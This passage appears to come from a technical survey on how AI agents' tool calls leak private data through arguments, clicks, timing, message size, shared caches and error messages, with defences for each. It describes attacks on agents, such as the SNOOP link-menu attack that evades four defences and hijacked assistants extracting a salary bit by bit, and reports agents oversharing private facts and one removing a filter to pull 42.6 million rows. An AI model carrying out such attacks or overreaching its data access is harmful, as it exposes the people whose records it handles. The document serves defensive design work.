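Without an approver, FLOWSH blocked all 40 attacks in which the planted text reached a model, even though the researchers let the attacker dictate everything the model wrote afterward. All 51 attacks succeeded when the shell had no restrictions. FLOWSH was less useful for tasks that involved untrusted data, completing 12 of 33 such runs without an approver, compared with all 18 of the others.

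FLOWSH also catches some implicit flows. Suppose a command checks whether Lindt's leave file contains the word "parental" and, if so, requests a page from the staffing agency. Opening the file makes the command confidential, even if it copies nothing. If the assistant has also read untrusted text, the proxy stops the request, so the agency sees nothing whatever kind of leave Lindt is on. But the policy in these tests, like FIDES's rule for email, lets a request through when everything the command depends on is trusted. An honest manager's check could therefore still reveal Lindt's leave to the agency. Kim and colleagues note that a company can remove this exception, but doing so leads to more approval requests.

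Their discussion of limitations covers background programs, unsupported network protocols and labels that are too coarse, but not implicit flows or exit codes. An exit code is the number from 0 to 255 that a command returns to show how it ended. A search for "parental" in Lindt's file can run without printing anything and return 0 if it finds the word and 1 if it doesn't. A script could return up to log₂ 256 = 8 bits this way, so two commands would be enough to reveal her exact salary.

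Kim and colleagues explain how FLOWSH labels a command's printed output and error text, but they don't mention a label for the exit code. Since FLOWSH returns the command's label with the result, an agent program could easily apply that label to the exit code too. Anyone who builds on FLOWSH should check that their agent program does this.

### Designing tools with fewer visible effects

A designer can make effects easier to control by separating reading from acting. If `read_email` also sends read receipts and loads remote images, the company can't let the assistant read mail without also letting it signal to the sender. A better `read_email` would only return the stored text, and a separate tool could send a receipt. `search_web` could likewise become two tools, one that searches documents stored inside the company and one that contacts the web.

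*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) similarly divides the 69 tools in AgentDojo, sorting them by hand into 44 that read the user's own data, 24 that write or act outwardly, and one, `get_webpage`, that reads from outside. Calls to the 44 skip the security checks, but calls to `get_webpage` don't, because the requested URL can carry data out. The researchers based this division on the tools' descriptions. In a real company, this approach would work only if the descriptions mentioned effects such as read receipts and lists of recent viewers.

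A tool's interface should state its side effects and let the caller turn off those it doesn't need. In Slack's messaging interface, a program can set `unfurl_links` and `unfurl_media` to `false` to stop link previews in its messages. Willison (2024) passes on a security researcher's advice to use these settings against leaks through link previews. For an agent's tools, previews should probably be off by default.

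A designer can also declare who sees each call. MCP tools have a metadata field, `_meta`, that accepts custom entries. A company could use it to record that the search provider sees every argument of `search_web`, and that the agent program must not call the tool speculatively. Ordinary MCP clients would ignore these entries, so the company's own program would have to read and enforce them.

The hardest rule to follow is that stored data shouldn't determine whether an external effect occurs. This rule applies the test for uniform errors to what an outsider can see instead of to the tool's reply.

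A tool's side effects can reveal private data without any help from the model. Suppose `get_staff_record` calculates when an employee on leave will return, and requests the dates of public holidays during the leave from an outside calendar service. The service receives a request only when a manager opens the record of someone on leave. If the service's operator can also see which office the request came from, they may be able to guess who is away. The company could avoid this by downloading the whole calendar once a year.

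The enquiry to the staffing agency is more difficult because the manager wants it to depend on Lindt's leave. The company could send the same enquiry on the first of every month, whether or not anyone is away, so that the email would reveal nothing about her. But the agency would have to answer many enquiries that lead to no business, and a manager who needed cover on the tenth would have to rely on prices quoted on the first.

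## What the choice of call tells an outsider

A company can do without read receipts, link previews and speculative calls, but its agents still have to make the calls that their tasks require. Whoever receives a required call sees its arguments. Even if the arguments contain nothing private, the receiver may be able to work out why the agent made the call.

### Arguments with more detail than the tool needs

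When a user asks an agent for the weather at their doctor's office, the agent's request gives the weather company the clinic's exact coordinates, even if the agent runs on the user's own computer. Shabista, Gupta and Raunak (2026) describe this leak in *Shadow Data in Tool Calls*. They built a small program that makes requests less specific before they leave the device.

A weather forecast doesn't need a location precise enough to single out a building. Latitude and longitude to four decimal places can do that, because they have about 6.5 trillion possible combinations and so carry up to 43 bits. The name of one of 200 cities carries at most 7.6 bits and would usually get much the same forecast.

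*ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) tested three models on 20 everyday requests that involved tools such as calendars, maps and email. Between 81% and 88% of the tool calls contained at least one private detail that the tool didn't need. When a user wanted to ask a manager for a day off, all three models mentioned the user's "severe anxiety and panic attacks" in the email. Instructions to share as little as possible lowered the rate only to between 36% and 76%.

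Those models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, but newer ones also overshare. *ArguShield* (Fu and Fu, 2026) tested four, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.7-Code, on 120 tasks in travel, shopping and healthcare. On ordinary tasks, the models completed 97% but sent 84% of the private values they should have left out or asked the user about. A privacy instruction in the prompt cut that 84% to about 4%, but it also cut task completion to 75%.

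Just before each call, Fu and Fu's own system checks where each value came from, whether the task needs it and whether this receiver should have it. It then sends the value, asks the user or removes it. This lowered the rate to 9%. Task completion was 97% with a simulated user who approved every request and 93% with one who refused them all.

### Narrower arguments and fixed destinations

A tool's designer can prevent much of this oversharing by declaring narrower arguments. Fu and Fu cite a count in which 37% of 2,344 tool specifications for OpenAI's custom GPTs had at least one loosely defined free-text argument, such as `query`, `notes` or `context`. The table compares three designs for a tool that gets leave rules from an outside provider.

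| Argument | Example | Most that the argument can reveal in one call |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | "parental leave pay on a salary of 84,000" | No fixed limit |
| One of four topics | `parental_leave` | log₂ 4 = 2 bits |
| None | The tool always fetches the complete guide | 0 bits |

The second design protects Mara Lindt's salary but may still reveal which kind of leave she is on. The third reveals neither, because the assistant fetches the whole guide and then finds the relevant page. This gives the model more to read, and it only works if the provider offers the guide as a whole.

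Where an argument has to stay, its declaration can include how much precision the tool needs. Li and Xu let a designer mark a location as needing only a city, and their software shortens any full address before the call goes out. They score the privacy cost of a call as

cost = Σ sensitivity × exposure × necessity,

summed over the private details in its arguments. Sensitivity runs from 1 to 4. Exposure runs from 0.2 for a tool on the user's device to 1 for an outside company with no data agreement. Necessity is 0 if the tool needs the detail and 1 if it doesn't. A weather query with the name and full address of a cancer hospital scores 4 + 3 + 3 = 10, for the hospital's name, the street and the postcode. "New York, NY" scores 0.

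On 307 calls by the three models, the software cut the total privacy penalty by 81% to 92%. The reduction was still 79% on 25 real tools whose designers had declared nothing about precision. But the penalty depends on honest declarations, because a tool that declares a home address necessary isn't penalized for collecting it. Li and Xu's software flags a tool as suspicious if it declares every field necessary.

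A designer can also set a call's destination in advance. `send_email` lets the assistant write to anyone, so a hijacked assistant can write to the attacker. The company could replace it with `notify_payroll` and `notify_hr`, each with an address set in the tool's code, so that the assistant can't choose an outside recipient.

Fixed destinations don't stop the assistant from sending too much to a permitted recipient. *ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 2,150 business tasks with no attacker involved. For each task, it marked which private facts each tool needed. In a clinic visit, for example, the payment tool needs the patient's type of insurance but not the symptom. Nine agents, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored between 92 and 98 out of 100 for completing the 1,150 tasks written for the benchmark. But they sent facts to tools that didn't need them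 in 17% to 29% of the cases where they could have.

The rate was much higher for some destinations, such as support tickets (51%) and notes handing a case to another team (35%). GPT-5.5 handled one clinic visit carefully at first, then copied the patient's name, phone number, symptom, insurance type and card digits into the summary for administrators. Free text was a large part of the problem. More than 80% of the non-empty `message`, `description` and `work_notes` fields contained at least one fact the recipient didn't need.

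Hu and colleagues did not give the agents these rules, which were strict for tickets, allowing little beyond status, priority and next steps. Some companies would want more in a ticket, but a company that agrees with the rules can build them into the tool by giving it three fields, `status`, `priority` and `next_action`, each with a fixed list of values. Adding a `notes` field would undo most of the benefit, because the model could put the facts that the rules exclude there. Filtering the notes is no substitute for narrow arguments. Rahman and Kim (2026) found in *The Framing Gap* that a filter that has to recognise a secret can miss it if the model writes it in a form the filter's designers didn't anticipate.

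### Leaks through clicks alone

An agent's choice of link can reveal private facts even though it involves no free text. In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) sent shopping agents to Amazon and eBay with requests that included irrelevant personal details. For example, a user who wanted glucose test strips might also have mentioned a recent divorce. An agent could reveal the divorce by typing it into the search box or by clicking on a related filter or product.

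With GPT-4o and one browsing program, the researchers counted 905 direct disclosures on Amazon through clicks and other navigation, and 182 through typed text. Their conclusion that behaviour reveals about five times as much as text is based only on these direct disclosures. Most indirect disclosures, such as a search for "single mom" products, were in typed text, and including them brings the totals to 950 and 507, a ratio of a little under two. On eBay, the same model and program made more direct disclosures in text (58) than through navigation (28). How much clicks reveal therefore depends heavily on the site, but a company that checks only text would miss a large share of the leaks.

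In a small test with 13 users' profiles, telling the agent not to use irrelevant information raised disclosures from 59 to 86 per 100 actions. Removing the irrelevant facts before the agent saw them worked better because, as with narrow return values, the agent couldn't reveal what it had never received. It also raised task completion by up to 18 percentage points.

### Six ways to read an agent's behaviour

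Liang and colleagues studied a site that, unlike the shopping sites, arranges its pages to find out about an agent's user. In their example, a user asks why flu can be deadlier than COVID-19 in children. The agent follows a link from a medical page to the attacker's site, which offers one page on clinical outcomes and another on biological mechanisms. The agent opens the second, which leads to a page on immune response and another on how the disease develops, and it chooses immune response. From these two clicks, the attacker learns that the agent is looking into immune response, without seeing the user's question or the agent's requests to other sites.

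Links are one of six channels that Liang and colleagues compared. In each test, the attacker had to work out which of four topics the agent needed, so a random guess would be right 25% of the time.

| Channel | What the site observes | Most that one signal can carry | Signal appeared (%) | Topic identified when it appeared (%) | Estimated bits learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Which of *k* links the agent opens | log₂ *k* bits | 98.7 | 93.8 | 1.57 |
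| Presence | Whether the agent makes a particular request | 1 bit | 95.8 | 89.6 | 1.35 |
| Count | Which of *k* possible numbers of requests it makes | log₂ *k* bits | 90.2 | 73.5 | 0.75 |
| Order | The order in which it opens *m* pages | log₂ *m*! bits | 94.1 | 67.9 | 0.59 |
| Size | How much of a file it downloads, in *b* ranges | log₂ *b* bits | 41.5 | 62.4 | 0.45 |
| Timing | How long it waits, in *b* intervals | log₂ *b* bits | 87.3 | 58.6 | 0.37 |

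Presence needed two rounds because one yes or no can't distinguish four topics. The last column converts the accuracy, *p*, into bits. It assumes that the topics are equally likely and that wrong guesses fall evenly on the other three:

bits = 2 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/3).

A perfect channel would give 2 bits. Choice comes fairly close, while timing gives less than a fifth of that. Choice and presence are reliable because the agent's interest directly determines the request. The other four also depend on how the agent's software handles requests, which a tool's designer can change. If `search_web` keeps a copy of each page, it won't request the same page repeatedly, so the count is less informative. Fetching pages in parallel scrambles their order, and always downloading whole files removes differences in size, but none of these changes hides which link the agent wanted.

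An attacker doesn't necessarily learn more from a longer list of links. With 16 clearly different links, accuracy fell to 50%, which by the same kind of calculation gives about 1.05 bits, less than the 1.57 bits from four links. When the topics overlapped, accuracy was 62% with four links and 13% with 16. An attacker therefore does better with several short menus in a row. For the most specific topics tested, the attacker was right 49% of the time when narrowing down in steps, compared with 14% when asking everything at once.

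### Reconstructing questions and profiles

SNOOP, the attack that Liang and colleagues built, automates this narrowing. It starts with broad subjects and offers more specific links after each click. If the agent ignores a menu, SNOOP can repeat it, go back a step or switch to another part of the task. It saves its progress between visits. A language model then guesses the user's question from the recorded choices. Over several questions, SNOOP also builds a profile of the user.

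The researchers tested SNOOP on four agents (Codex, OpenHands, IterResearch and Open Deep Research), each running on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The tasks were 500 questions from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and 378 turns from iKAT, a collection of conversations in which each user has a known profile.

They scored the guesses by F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the attacker's guesses that are correct, and recall is the share of the true facts that the attacker found:

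F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

SNOOP averaged 0.89 out of 1 on the concepts in the StackExchange questions, 0.79 on those in the dialogues and 0.80 on the users' profiles. A near miss, such as "endocrine disease" for "type 2 diabetes", earned half marks. The attack needed about six menus per question. It was worse at identifying what the user wanted to do, such as compare two things or get a recommendation, and was right about 70% of the time on StackExchange and 65% in the dialogues.

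These F1 scores exclude attempts in which the agent never made a readable series of choices (6% of attempts on StackExchange and 17% in the dialogues). In a separate test with Codex and GPT-5.5, the researchers counted such failures as zero, and SNOOP still scored 0.81 and 0.80 on questions. When they replaced the agent's real choices with random ones, the scores fell to 0.10 and 0.09, so the information came from the choices and not from good guesses by the attacker's model.

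The results don't show how often an attacker could get an agent to visit the site. The researchers ran the agents beforehand, saw which pages they opened early in their searches, and added the attacker's link to 2,600 of those pages. A real attacker would have to get links onto the right pages without that knowledge. The attacker in Lindt's case doesn't have this problem, because the assistant has to visit the conference site anyway.

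Users would probably not notice the attack. With Codex and GPT-5.5, the agent's answers on StackExchange covered 87% of the concepts in the accepted answers, compared with 93% without the attack.

### Why four defences made little difference

Liang and colleagues then tried four existing defences: Spotlighting, which marks web content as untrusted; Firewalls, which filters what goes into and comes out of tools; Task Shield, which blocks calls that don't serve the user's task; and FIDES. None lowered any of the three F1 scores by more than 0.03.

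The first three defenses look for things that SNOOP doesn't need. Its pages contain no instruction to send private data, the requests contain no private text to filter out, and opening a relevant link serves the user's task.

FIDES has a weak effect because it guarantees explicit secrecy, which doesn't cover what the agent's choice of action reveals. SNOOP relies on that choice, because the link the agent picks depends on the question.

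The researchers labelled the user's questions and private context as confidential, so a stricter FIDES policy could have stopped the attack by blocking every request to an outside site that the agent made after reading them. But that would also have blocked nearly all web research. The policy they used must have let most of these requests through, because the share of StackExchange attempts that produced a readable series of choices fell only from 94% to 92% with FIDES on.

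### Fetching every link

Liang and colleagues propose a defence called Selection-Obfuscated Retrieval (SOR), which changes how the web tool fetches pages. It works in three stages:

1. **Fetch everything.** When the agent opens an outside page, the tool downloads all the pages it links to, whatever the task, and stores copies.
2. **Choose locally.** The agent reads and selects from the copies. Following a link to a stored page sends no request.
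3. **Mix later requests.** If the agent needs a page that isn't stored, the tool fetches it together with others picked at random, in random order.

On the conference site, `search_web` would download all four pages for speakers, and the assistant would then read only the one that applies to Lindt. The attacker's log would contain the same four page requests whatever her status. The extra downloads don't depend on the task, so unlike a speculative call, they reveal nothing about it.

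SOR greatly reduced the attack's precision, but not its recall.

| Target | Measure | No defence | SOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange questions | Precision | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| | Recall | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| | F1 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| iKAT profiles | Precision | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| | Recall | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| | F1 | 0.80 | 0.39 |

F1 on the dialogue questions fell from 0.79 to 0.30. (The F1 scores in the table are averages over individual cases, so they differ slightly from what the formula gives for the average precision and recall.)

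Recall stayed high because SOR still requests the pages the agent wants, along with many others. An attacker who takes every request as a sign of interest will therefore list nearly all the true facts and many false ones. In Lindt's case, if the attacker concludes from the four requests that she is attending, on holiday, on sick leave and on parental leave, one of the four is right. Recall is 100%, precision is 25% and F1 is 0.40, although the attacker has learned nothing about her status.

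An F1 of 0.39 is therefore a poor guide to how much still leaks under SOR. The score could come mostly from long lists of this kind, or reflect some real information. A more direct test would compare the site's logs from two runs that differ only in Lindt's leave status.

The attacker still sees that the assistant visited the conference site, and the search company still sees the text of each query, since SOR changes only how the tool follows links. The third stage is weaker than the first because the page the agent needs influences the requests. An attacker could probably pick out pages about parental leave if they turn up in every batch while the random ones keep changing.

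Another weakness is that no tool can download an unlimited number of pages. An attacker could fill a page with links and put the revealing ones beyond the limit, so that the assistant would have to request them in the third stage. Liang and colleagues tested SOR against the same attack as before, and an attacker who knew about the defence might do better.

The main drawback of SOR is extra traffic. Page fetches rose from 6.5 to 27.9 per StackExchange question (4.3 times as many) and from 5.9 to 26.4 per dialogue turn (4.5 times as many). The models used 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tokens and took about 1.3 times as long. The researchers did not report whether the agents' answers got better or worse. A company could limit the overhead by using SOR only for tasks that involve confidential records.

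### Reading and acting

SOR suits reading, because the agent can ignore a page it didn't need, but not purchases or messages. If the assistant hid its choice of staffing agency by hiring from all four, the company would pay for three sets of temporary staff it didn't want. Emailing all four would waste the agencies' time and tell three more of them that the company might need cover.

Opening some links also triggers an action, such as confirming a booking or cancelling a subscription. A tool that downloads every link on a page could trigger such actions by accident. The tool should fetch pages without the company's login details, and should not use SOR on pages reached through personal links, such as those in an invitation to one speaker.

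When a tool performs an action, the designer can make different secrets lead to the same call. The assistant can read about all four options on the conference site in private, but if Lindt is away, it eventually has to tell the organisers that she can't attend. A `withdraw_speaker` tool could take only her name and send one fixed sentence, "This speaker is unable to attend." The organisers would receive the same message for holiday, sick leave and parental leave, so they wouldn't learn the reason for her absence from it.

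## Timing, message size and shared state

A call to `withdraw_speaker` has to cross a network, where encryption hides the message's contents but an observer can still see when it is sent, how large it is and which server it goes to.

TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, barely changes the size of a message. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, give the relation as

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + *C*,

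where *C* is a small constant. If a leave file takes up 3,000 bytes and an error 120, anyone on the path can tell which of them a tool returned. An observer can usually also read the name of a site, but not the rest of the web address. An internet provider would see that the company's assistant visited the conference site, but not which of the four links it opened, unless the four pages differ in size.

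### Recognising agents and tasks

Tool calls give an agent's traffic a recognisable pattern of timing and size. When an agent creates an image, for example, it sends a short text description, pauses, and then sends a large burst of data. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) present AgentPrint, an attack that exploits this pattern. It monitors the encrypted link between a user and a hosted agent, counts the packets and bytes in each short interval, and feeds the counts to a neural network.

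AgentPrint identified the right agent out of 50 with an F1 of 0.866, and the right type of behaviour out of five with an F1 of 0.924. The researchers then guessed each user's occupation, from 12 broad categories, based on which agents the user relied on. The right category was among the top three guesses for 73.9% of simulated users in jobs that use language models heavily, and for 58.9% of simulated users across all jobs. Top-three accuracy for 49 real people was 69.1%. Three random guesses would include the right category about 25% of the time.

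The researchers wrote their prompts to trigger each agent's most distinctive functions, so everyday use would probably be harder to recognise. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) points out that an observer also needs to be on the network path and have a trained model for each agent. Even then, the observer gets only a probable answer.

Traffic can also reveal the kind of task. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded traffic from teams of agents working on ten kinds of task, such as fixing bugs or analysing contracts. A classifier identified the kind of task from this traffic with up to 90.7% accuracy. But all the agents ran on one small model on a local server, and the observer knew when each task began and ended. Neither condition would usually hold on the open internet.

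### Inferring a question from the sites visited

A research agent may contact 70 to 140 domains to answer one question. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, tested how much an internet provider could infer from the list. The attack has three steps:

1. The observer runs a similar agent on public questions and records which domains it visits.
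2. The observer gives a language model five of these questions with their domain lists, followed by the list from the real user's agent.
3. The model guesses the user's question.

In the main test of 20 questions, another model scored how closely each guess matched the original question, from 0 to 1. The guesses averaged 0.77 for the purpose of the question and 0.74 for the type of source it called for, but only 0.52 for its specific subject. An observer might therefore learn that a manager is researching leave rules without learning which kind of leave. Adding the times of the visits did not consistently improve the guesses.

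Jeong and colleagues also simulated a week of browsing by invented people and recovered up to 19 of their 32 personal traits with high accuracy. This result probably overstates the risk to real users, because the researchers deliberately built some of the traits into the questions.

Running one decoy question alongside the real one lowered the score for purpose from 0.77 to 0.61. Cutting the number of domains to a tenth had the same effect and barely changed the quality of the agent's reports (8.54 compared with 8.55). Cutting domains is the better defence because it also saves work. A designer can build it into `search_web` by capping the number of sites per task, or by preferring large general sites such as Wikipedia, which people visit for many reasons.

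### Topics from a stream of text

Many model providers stream each reply, sending every token (a word or part of a word) as soon as the model generates it, so packet sizes follow token lengths. McDonald and Bar Or tested whether an eavesdropper could use these sizes, and the gaps between packets, to recognise a topic. They asked 28 models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, repeating each version 100 times, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations and tested them on versions of the question not used in training.

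The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, on which guessing would get about 50% and a perfect classifier 100%. The lowest result was 71.2%, for Amazon's Nova Lite.

For 17 models, McDonald and Bar Or also project that an eavesdropper could find 5% to 20% of conversations about money laundering with no false alarms if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned that topic. This estimate is fragile because it rests on only 11,716 unrelated questions. Even if a classifier had raised no false alarms on any of them, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 1 in 3,900. At that rate, an eavesdropper who caught 20% of the target conversations would raise about 13 false alarms for each one caught.

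Providers can respond in three ways, none of which fully worked on GPT-4o mini, one of the more stubborn cases:

| Defence | Score before (%) | Score after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding text of random length to each message | 97.5 | 92.9 |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2 | 94.8 |
| Injecting fake packets | 98.1 | 93.3 |

Sending tokens in groups worked much better on most of the other models tested. Fake packets typically doubled or tripled the traffic. OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI deployed fixes in 2025, after the researchers collected their data, so the scores don't describe those services today. According to *SkillWatermark* (2026), padding and grouping have also defeated an older attack that reconstructed replies from token lengths.

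A tool's designer can't change how a provider streams text, but the developer of the agent program can often turn streaming off. The company assistant doesn't need to receive a tool call word by word. If the whole call arrives at once, an eavesdropper sees only its total size and how long it took.

### When a fast reply gives the answer away

A tool can add a timing leak of its own. Suppose `get_leave_file` returns the same error to every refused caller but looks for the file before checking permission. The error takes 30 milliseconds (ms) if there is no file and 70 ms if the tool has to load one. Anyone who can time the call learns whether Lindt is on leave.

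Checking permission first removes this leak. But the tool still has to do the lookup for permitted callers, and a network operator between the assistant and the personnel server can time it. The model normally sees only text, but it can get the timing if the agent program adds timestamps to results or lets the model run code that times a call. A hijacked assistant could then relay that information.

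### Rounding times up

The usual remedy is bucketing, in which a program releases its results only at a few fixed times. The tool starts a timer when a request arrives and holds the finished reply until the next permitted time. If the work is unfinished at the last permitted time, the tool has to stop and return the uniform error, because a later reply would be an extra signal.

Suppose a lookup takes 32 ms for someone at work, 71 ms for someone on holiday, 130 ms for someone on sick leave and 310 ms for someone on parental leave, because their files are progressively longer. As before, 85% of staff are at work and 5% are on each kind of leave.

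| Permitted reply times (ms) | What the time reveals | Most it can carry in one call | Average reply time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Exact leave status, perhaps more | No fixed limit | 53 |
| 50, 100, 200 or 400 | Exact leave status | log₂ 4 = 2 bits | 78 |
| 200 or 400 | Whether the person is on parental leave | 1 bit | 210 |
| 400 | Nothing | 0 bits | 400 |

Four permitted reply times carry at most 2 bits per call, but here that is enough to reveal Lindt's exact status. The designer has to count the reply times and also check which secrets share one. *Quantitative Mitigation of Timing Side Channels* (2019) treats this as an optimisation problem, merging groups of reply times while keeping the added delay within a limit. The general problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method for large cases, but a designer with four groups can easily compare every option.

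Using the same reply time for every call is probably practical for many agent tools. A 400 ms reply adds little delay when an agent spends several seconds generating its next step, though 50 lookups in a row would take 20 seconds.

Random delays are a weaker defence, because an observer who can time the same call repeatedly can average them out. *Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland* (2015) notes that researchers have built timing channels that work despite added noise.

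### How the leak grows over many calls

Bucketing limits how much information each call can leak, but not how much can leak over many calls. In *A Formal Analysis of Timing Channel Security via Bucketing*, Terauchi and Antonopoulos construct a system that always sends the same reply, at one of two times. The caller chooses a position in the secret, and the time reveals the bit at that position, so *n* calls are enough to extract a secret of *n* bits. The ten-question search for Lindt's salary would also work if the answers came only from reply times.

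They also prove that bucketing does protect a secret if the reply time doesn't depend on anything the caller chooses and the replies themselves are safe. In the simplest case, the same record always gives the same reply time, so four permitted times reveal at most 2 bits about Lindt however often the assistant asks. Cryptographers get a similar effect by blinding, which randomises an input before the computation so that an attacker can't control the running time. *Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks* (Köpf and Smith, 2010) proves that blinding and bucketing together keep a semantically secure public-key system secure against timing attacks.

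Predictive mitigation limits total leakage directly. In *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels*, Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010) wrap a program in a component that delays its outputs. They show that this can keep leakage within any chosen limit, with some loss of speed. The component predicts when each reply will be ready and releases it at that time. If a reply is late, the component switches to a longer prediction, and only these switches leak information. In *Predictive mitigation of timing channels in interactive systems*, Zhang, Askarov and Myers (2011) extended the method to services with many clients.

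Suppose the staff tool starts by replying after 50 ms, moves up to 100, 200 or 400 ms when a lookup runs late, and never moves back down. Over 1,000 calls, an observer can see at most C(1003, 3) different sequences of reply times, because the times can only rise. The total leak is at most

log₂ C(1003, 3) ≈ 27 bits,

compared with up to 2,000 bits if each call could use any of the four times. The low total doesn't protect everyone equally. If Lindt's record causes the first 400 ms reply, the observer learns that she is on parental leave, while everyone looked up after her is hidden. Every later call also takes 400 ms, so a designer who already knows the longest lookup time should simply use it from the start.

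### Padding sizes and pages

Sizes can follow the same rule as times. A designer could pad every reply of the staff tool to 1, 4 or 16 kilobytes:

1. The tool compresses the reply, if it uses compression at all. Compressing afterwards would shrink the padding away.
2. It adds filler up to the next permitted size, for errors as well as records.
3. The agent program removes the filler before the model reads the reply, so the padding uses no tokens.

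If a tool's replies are padded to one of three sizes, the size can reveal up to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits per call. If the tool also has four possible reply times, an observer can see 12 combinations of size and time, which can reveal up to 3.6 bits per call. Requests need padding too, because a longer name makes a longer request.

Padding long lists to a single size can add a lot of blank data, so a tool can instead return them in pages of equal size. Suppose a tool lists everyone on leave in a company of 200. The list's exact length has 201 possible values, so it reveals up to 7.7 bits. If each page holds 20 names, with blank rows filling the last one, an observer sees only how many pages the assistant fetched, from one to ten, which reveals up to 3.3 bits. Always fetching all ten pages would reduce this to zero, but most of the data would be blank.

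### State shared between customers

Customers of the same service often share a cache, a rate limit or a queue, and each can detect the others' effects on it, so an observer doesn't always need access to the network.

Model providers cache the beginnings of prompts to avoid processing them again. A cached prompt gets a faster reply, so a customer who sends a guess and gets a quick answer can infer that someone else recently sent the same text. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found seven providers, including OpenAI, that shared a cache among all their users.

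Many providers have since separated their caches by account or organisation, but an intermediary can undo the separation. Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, tested three providers directly and through OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to many of them. One account sent a random prompt of 4,096 tokens, and a second account then sent a prompt with the same first 95%. Fahey found no sharing between accounts that contacted the providers directly. Through OpenRouter, which used its own credentials for everyone, all three showed some:

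- **Groq** reported cached text in every test that returned a count.
- **Fireworks** replied about 40 ms faster on average.
- **OpenAI** reported cached text in 4.8% of tests.

The sharing disappeared when customers supplied their own provider credentials.

Fahey detected shared caches but didn't extract anyone's prompt. The cache matches text from the beginning, so an attacker looking for Lindt's leave status would first have to know or guess everything that precedes it in the assistant's prompt. Still, two of the providers showed whether text was cached in a reply field, `cached_tokens`, so no timing was necessary. A tool that marks its results as "from cache" has the same flaw if customers share the cache.

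Shared rate limits can leak information in a similar way. Suppose two customers of the search company share a limit of 100 searches a minute, and one of them is the attacker. If the service refuses the attacker's 61st search in a minute, the attacker can work out that the other customer's assistant has made 40. If the customers share a queue, the attacker can also tell roughly when the assistant is busy, because the attacker's own searches slow down.

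The fix is to give each customer a separate cache, quota and share of processing capacity. The search company then has to fetch a popular page once for each customer, and one customer may have to wait while another's capacity sits idle. Separate prompt caches should cost less, because a company would still get the discount on cached input whenever its own prompts repeat. Fahey reports that this discount is 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5 models.

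When a company's employees have different permissions, the tool should keep separate cached results for each set of permissions, not just for each customer. Otherwise, if an HR assistant has just opened Lindt's leave file, the cached copy could make the tool refuse the managers' assistant faster. Public material can stay in a shared cache if the tool downloads it on a fixed schedule, because its presence then reveals nothing about who asked for it.

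### Who can fix each leak

| Leak | Who can limit it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Time and size of a tool's replies | Tool designer | Check permission first; use fixed times and sizes |
| Shared tool caches, limits and queues | Tool provider | Separate them by customer and permission |
| Sites the agent visits | Designer of the web tool; company network staff | Visit fewer sites, keep stored copies or use a VPN |
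| Rhythm of a hosted agent's traffic | Agent's host | Send updates of equal size at regular intervals |
| Size and timing of streamed text | Model provider; agent developer | Pad or group tokens; turn streaming off |
| Shared prompt caches | Model provider; any gateway | Separate them by customer |

A virtual private network (VPN) hides site names from the internet provider by sending all traffic through another company's servers. That company can then see the names, so the assistant's employer has to trust it with them.

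## Debugging and recovery when errors say little

Uniform errors remove information that the assistant and its maintainers would otherwise use, whereas padding and fixed reply times slow a tool down without changing its answers. Most published advice for tool developers is to give the model more detail when a call fails.

### The advice to be specific

Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* recommends error messages that include guidance on how the model can fix its call, such as a sample of correctly formatted input. It advises against opaque codes and tracebacks (records of where a program crashed).

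The current Model Context Protocol specification similarly describes tool execution errors as "actionable feedback". This category covers failures of an underlying service, invalid input and violations of business rules. Until the November 2025 revision, it was unclear whether invalid input belonged there, and some programs caught these errors without showing them to the model. The proposal behind the change, *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, gives the example of a flight-booking tool that rejects past dates. When a user gave only a day and month, the code editor Cursor typically sent a date in 2024. It then repeated the request three times because the reason for the rejection never reached its model.

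The protocol's official software kits differ in how much error detail they send to the model. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, the guide for TypeScript, a tool that can't find a note replies with the names of all the notes it has. If `get_leave_file` did the same, one misspelled name would produce a list of everyone on leave. The TypeScript kit also sends the model the text of any exception. According to Model Context Protocol's *Handling errors*, the guide for Python, the Python kit sends only error messages that the developer wrote for the model. After an unexpected crash, it reports only that the call failed and keeps the details in the server's log. The same careless code could therefore leak Mara Lindt's leave status through the TypeScript kit but not through the Python one.

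### Where the two sides conflict

An agent can't correct a mistake that the API doesn't reveal, and its attempts to do so may themselves leak data. *SilentProbe* (2026) studied agents using real APIs. In 94 runs, the agent's last call returned no rows and no explanation. In 11 of these, the agent had tried other search terms, such as "security" and "infosec", but none worked because the API accepted only terms that the agent had never seen. One agent removed its filter and received 42.6 million rows. An assistant that did this with a personnel database could retrieve far more private data than a helpful error message would have revealed.

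Vague errors can also make an honest assistant behave like an attacker. If `check_bonus` returns only "Bonus not accepted", an assistant trying to award Lindt the largest permitted bonus may submit one amount after another. It would then work out her salary without any prompt injection.

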